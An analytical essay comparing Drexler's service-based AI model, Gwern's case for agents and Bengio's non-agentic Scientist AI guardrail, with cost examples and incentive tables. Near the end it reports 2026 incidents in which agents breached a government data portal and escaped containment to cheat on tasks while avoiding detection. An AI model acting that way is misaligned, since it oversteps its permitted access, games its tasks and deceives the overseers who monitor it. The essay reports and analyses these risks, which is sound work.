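Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Since then developers have mostly built AI products on foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Many readers had taken CAIS to predict that developers would instead train a separate system for each task.

Adapting a shared general model costs less than training separate systems once there are enough tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that training a system from scratch costs $100 million per task, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each adaptation. For ten tasks, the costs are about equal. For 1,000 tasks, separate systems cost $100 billion and the general model costs $2 billion.

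In 2023 Drexler defended his model by arguing that it describes the roles systems play, not how developers train them. A language model can translate, summarize or answer medical questions, and developers can fit it to one of these roles with extra training or instructions. He argued that generality makes such specialization easier. But he conceded that language models suggested general agents were easier to build than he had thought, and that they weakened his claim that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable.

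The defence fits Drexler's original account of translation, in which a service uses broad knowledge for a narrow task, but it fits less well with his argument from optimization. A translation service built on a general language model retains many unrelated skills, and only its instructions and its limited access to other systems restrict it to translating. Drexler also wanted diverse systems to find one another's mistakes, which is harder when services are built on the same model and may share its flaws.

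### Evidence on combined systems

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large test of how well divided systems perform. The researchers compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, using language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They held tools, instructions and computing budgets constant across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering.

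| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Financial reasoning, central coordinator | 80.8% better than a single agent |
| Web navigation, agents communicating directly | 9.2% better |
| Step-by-step planning, all multi-agent designs | 39% to 70% worse |
| Amplification of errors, agents working independently | 17.2 times |
| Amplification of errors, central coordinator | 4.4 times |

The results for planning support Ngo's claim that some work is hard to divide. Each agent has only part of the context, and the messages between agents leave things out. Financial analysis splits into separate pieces more easily, which fits Drexler's model. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so the benefit of dividing a given task may disappear as models improve. Kim and colleagues could predict the best design for 87% of held-out configurations,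 but their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

The central coordinator limited errors by checking the agents' work before combining it. This supports Drexler's case for systems that check one another, but it also gives developers a reason to build the kind of overseer that worries Ngo.

Coordination also costs money. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests of application development, each agent processed the least text when about eight agents worked together. In larger groups, both the total and the amount per agent rose.

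Neither experiment tests CAIS directly. Kim and colleagues compared systems of general language models acting as agents with a single agent of the same kind. They did not test bounded services that developers had optimized for one task each. The results therefore show the drawbacks of dividing work among general agents. Specialized services might coordinate better through fixed interfaces, or worse because each has less information about the whole job.

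### Automated AI research

Drexler's forecast about AI research has held up better than the common reading of his model as one system per task. He expected partial automation to speed up the field well before AI could do all the research, and warned against looking only at full automation. By 2023 he could point to language models that generated training data for other language models. He had also suggested watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of faster progress, and outside evaluators now study it. In May the evaluation organisation METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic, partly for failing to account for the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research and development. METR later published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

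Using language models to train language models resembles the feedback Drexler described, in which AI tools help people build better AI and no model has to rewrite itself. But his 2019 examples were programs that searched for network designs or training settings, while language models are general systems that can also work as agents. Drexler also wanted to keep the development process separate from its products, whereas developers sell language models and use them to help develop their successors.

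## Could non-agentic AI compete? Gwern's objection and Bengio's Scientist AI

Drexler proposed dividing work among specialized systems. Another option is to keep one general system but remove its agency, so that it predicts and explains while people decide what to do. This would keep the cost advantage of general models. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems would still lose to agents, because agents are worth more economically and because agency makes a system more intelligent.

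### Waiting for a person

If a person has to approve every step, the person's time limits the speed of the whole process. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the speed. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast.

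The gain from removing the person also grows as the software gets faster. If a decision takes one second, and the person and the software each account for half of it, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the software is 100 times faster, a decision takes 0.505 seconds with the person and 0.005 without, so removing the person makes the process 101 times faster.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

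How much this matters depends on h. An ethics committee may take weeks to approve a clinical trial, but the trial takes years, so skipping the committee would save little time. Drexler similarly argues that strategic decisions usually leave time for people. Gwern's argument is strongest for work made up of many quick steps, such as writing and testing software. He accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

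### Does agency improve prediction?

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose what to compute, which examples to study and which experiments to run. For instance, a medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. He finds similar choices inside neural networks, where attention concentrates computation on the most relevant parts of the input.

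Much of this is not agency in Carlsmith's sense. Nearly all language models use attention, which gives some words more weight than others and does not require a plan. A trial can stop early by following a rule statisticians wrote in advance. Choosing experiments in the outside world is a harder case, because a system that only predicts cannot collect missing data.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered this objection in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that a good predictor can also estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment can help to choose between them only if they predict different results, and it would settle the question if they confidently predict opposite ones. The system can rank the experiments and people can run the best one, though the work then has to wait for people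 again.

Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. He argues that an agent can act as a tool by choosing only to answer questions, so it does as well as a tool where taking actions doesn't help and better where it does.

He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. With a limited training budget, the agent may not learn when to stop, and a tool trained on the same budget could do better. The proof also leaves out the cost of accidents. Suppose an agent earns $10 more per job than a tool, but one in 10,000 of the agent's jobs causes a $200,000 accident. The expected cost of accidents is $20 per job, so the tool is worth $10 more per job. The agent could avoid this loss by not acting in the dangerous cases, but only if it could recognise them.

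Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. But he replies to Gwern that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict static data. He estimated that for models like GPT-3.5, 99.9% of the training computation went to prediction, with only a light adaptation afterwards to make a useful chatbot.

The evidence since then is mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. It later put the cost of training its R1 model this way at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the model it started from. Most of the money still went to training the model to predict, but reinforcement learning made a large difference. Some developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning.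 When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

On the other hand, researchers at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that, given enough attempts, pretrained models often solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. This suggests that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already find, which fits Barak's view. But reliability is much of what customers pay for, especially when a task takes hundreds of steps. And if most of an agent's ability comes from prediction, turning a predictor into an agent may take little extra work. Barak's reply therefore weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence more than his argument about economic pressure.

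### When 90% of the benefits isn't enough

Even if non-agentic AI could provide most of the benefits of AI, the remainder might be enough to make agents worth building for their builders. As a made-up example, suppose AI could produce $1 trillion in benefits, and non-agentic AI alone could produce $900 billion. Agents would add the last $100 billion, all of which would go to their builders, but would also cause $500 billion in expected harm. The builders would bear only $25 billion of that harm, and other people would bear the rest. The builders would therefore have an incentive to build agents, even though the total expected harm exceeds the added benefit.

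| Situation | Builders' gain from agents | Harm they bear | Net result for builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm falls on others | $100 billion | $25 billion | +$75 billion |
| Builders bear all the harm | $100 billion | $500 billion | −$400 billion |
| Builders bear all the harm, but the winner takes $450 billion from rivals | $550 billion | $500 billion | +$50 billion |

In the first case they build, although society as a whole loses $400 billion. Making them pay for all the harm, for example through liability law, would remove the incentive. Making them pay for anything over 20% of it would be enough, since that would cost them more than the $100 billion they gain.

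A race for a decisive lead can restore the incentive. The $450 billion in the last row only moves from one company or country to another, so the winner gains even though society as a whole does not. A builder may also expect a rival to go ahead regardless, and would then count only the harm its own system adds, which could be far less than $500 billion.

Carlsmith's condition for reassurance is that APS systems not be uniquely useful, and non-agentic AI could capture most of the benefits without meeting it. In the first row of the table, the extra value of agents would have to fall from $100 billion to below $25 billion before builders lost interest in them, so non-agentic AI would have to provide more than 97.5% of the total value.

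Bengio himself called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" at Davos in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) have nonetheless proposed a general system without agency, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In their design, a world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and a question-answering "inference machine" uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

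The system does not rely only on the most likely theory. It considers many theories and gives each one's answer a weight according to how probable the theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

For example, suppose an AI agent wants to delete some files from a hospital's server. According to one theory, which is 70% probable, the files are duplicates and deleting them has a 1% chance of causing harm. According to another, which is 30% probable, they are the only copies and the chance of harm is 80%. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 25%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%.

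Scientist AI should be able to model agents, including deceptive ones, without having goals of its own. Its training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after it gives an answer, and it has no means of acting on its answers. It can also make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so an election forecast, for example, does not have to account for its own effect on voters.

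Bengio has since explained how the system could learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it. Developers would label most text as a record of what somebody said, and use a separate form for claims about the world. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it, and a shared false belief may be a better explanation than a flat Earth. Users could then ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it.

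Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI could help researchers make discoveries, help them design safer AI, or act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit set by people. For example, with a limit of 5%, it would stop an agent from deleting a hospital's files if it estimated a greater than 5% chance of harm.

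### What LawZero has built

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, had produced more theory than working technology by late 2026. Its main result is a safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that serious harm would usually require many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly rating dangerous actions as safe. Very few possible predictors would behave like this, and training would have no direct reason to favour them. They prove a bound of the form:

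probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. The bound is reassuring only if R is tiny and C is not too large. Bengio and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect both, but no measurements of a trained system. They also specify what the relabelling of text must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

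LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one option was to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch. Another was to adapt existing models, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. It aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article Be Giant published in November. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model and perhaps to reason better, but LawZero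 has yet to demonstrate this at scale.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Carlsmith suspected that sophisticated predictors in general need to plan, and finding a good explanation may require planning too. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates whether each is true. Bengio answers that training rewards these steps only for helping to explain a fixed set of data. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles anything that requires action. A hidden planner would have to show up in the explanations or keep making errors that training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the system might have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

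Planning which explanation to consider next would not by itself make Scientist AI an APS system. But the system would have a great deal of information about power, so its safety depends on training to keep that information out of any planning it does.

Users could also turn the system into an agent. The online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its answer, report what happened and ask again. One reader commented that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. Another replied that agents are worrying because their outputs are selected for their effects, whereas an honest predictor's answers do not depend on what people will do with them. This defends the predictor, but a loop of asking and acting that always takes the action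 with the highest predicted chance of success still selects actions for their effects, even if the predictions are honest.

Bengio now intends to build an agent of this kind. He told 80,000 Hours that agents are in demand, and that an honest predictor could become one by estimating which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. The same neural network would estimate both an action's chance of success and its risk of harm, and its developers would train it not to exploit cases where its estimate of harm is uncertain. Bengio believes similar mathematics can make this agent safe, but the 2026 safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor.

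The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also doubted that such a system would be competent at practical tasks such as using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. That might work, but DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can gain a lot from learning from its own attempts. By planning an agent, Bengio also in effect concedes much of Gwern's economic argument, because he aims to meet the demand for agents more safely instead of replacing them.

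The guardrail, too, is useful only if somebody has built agents. Wiblin estimated that training a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing required. Bengio agreed, although he thought a guardrail specialized in predicting harm might need less. A good guardrail would strengthen the case for agents. In the invented example, cutting the expected harm from $500 billion to $50 billion would make agents worth building for society as well as for their builders. Bengio presents the guardrail as a way to reduce risk and gain time while he develops the safer agent.

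### Does known risk deter builders?

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 offers a partial test. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in that year's incidents escaping containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection.

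The incidents led OpenAI to increase its monitoring, but it kept building agents. It wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. By November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

This is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a much larger danger. Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. A company might react very differently to an incident that killed people or threatened its survival. Like the invented example, though, the breach affected people outside the company that built the agent.

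### Benefits without superintelligent agents

In his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes gaining the benefits of superintelligence from creating superintelligent agents. He defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. People might gain its main benefits from non-agentic AI, from agents with uneven abilities, from fast agents only somewhat better than humans, or by enhancing human thinking. He notes that these routes may be slower or more expensive.

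Carlsmith says that people "avoid" the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, whether or not they get their benefits some other way. They "solve" it if they build such agents, prevent them from taking control, and can safely use their main abilities. By these definitions, a Scientist AI that only answered questions would be a way to avoid the problem, while Bengio's planned agent would be an attempt to solve it if it became superintelligent.

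Carlsmith requires only access to the main benefits, so $900 billion of the $1 trillion in the invented example would probably be enough. The builders would still have a reason to pursue the remaining $100 billion, though. Carlsmith concentrates on solving the problem because he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been better.
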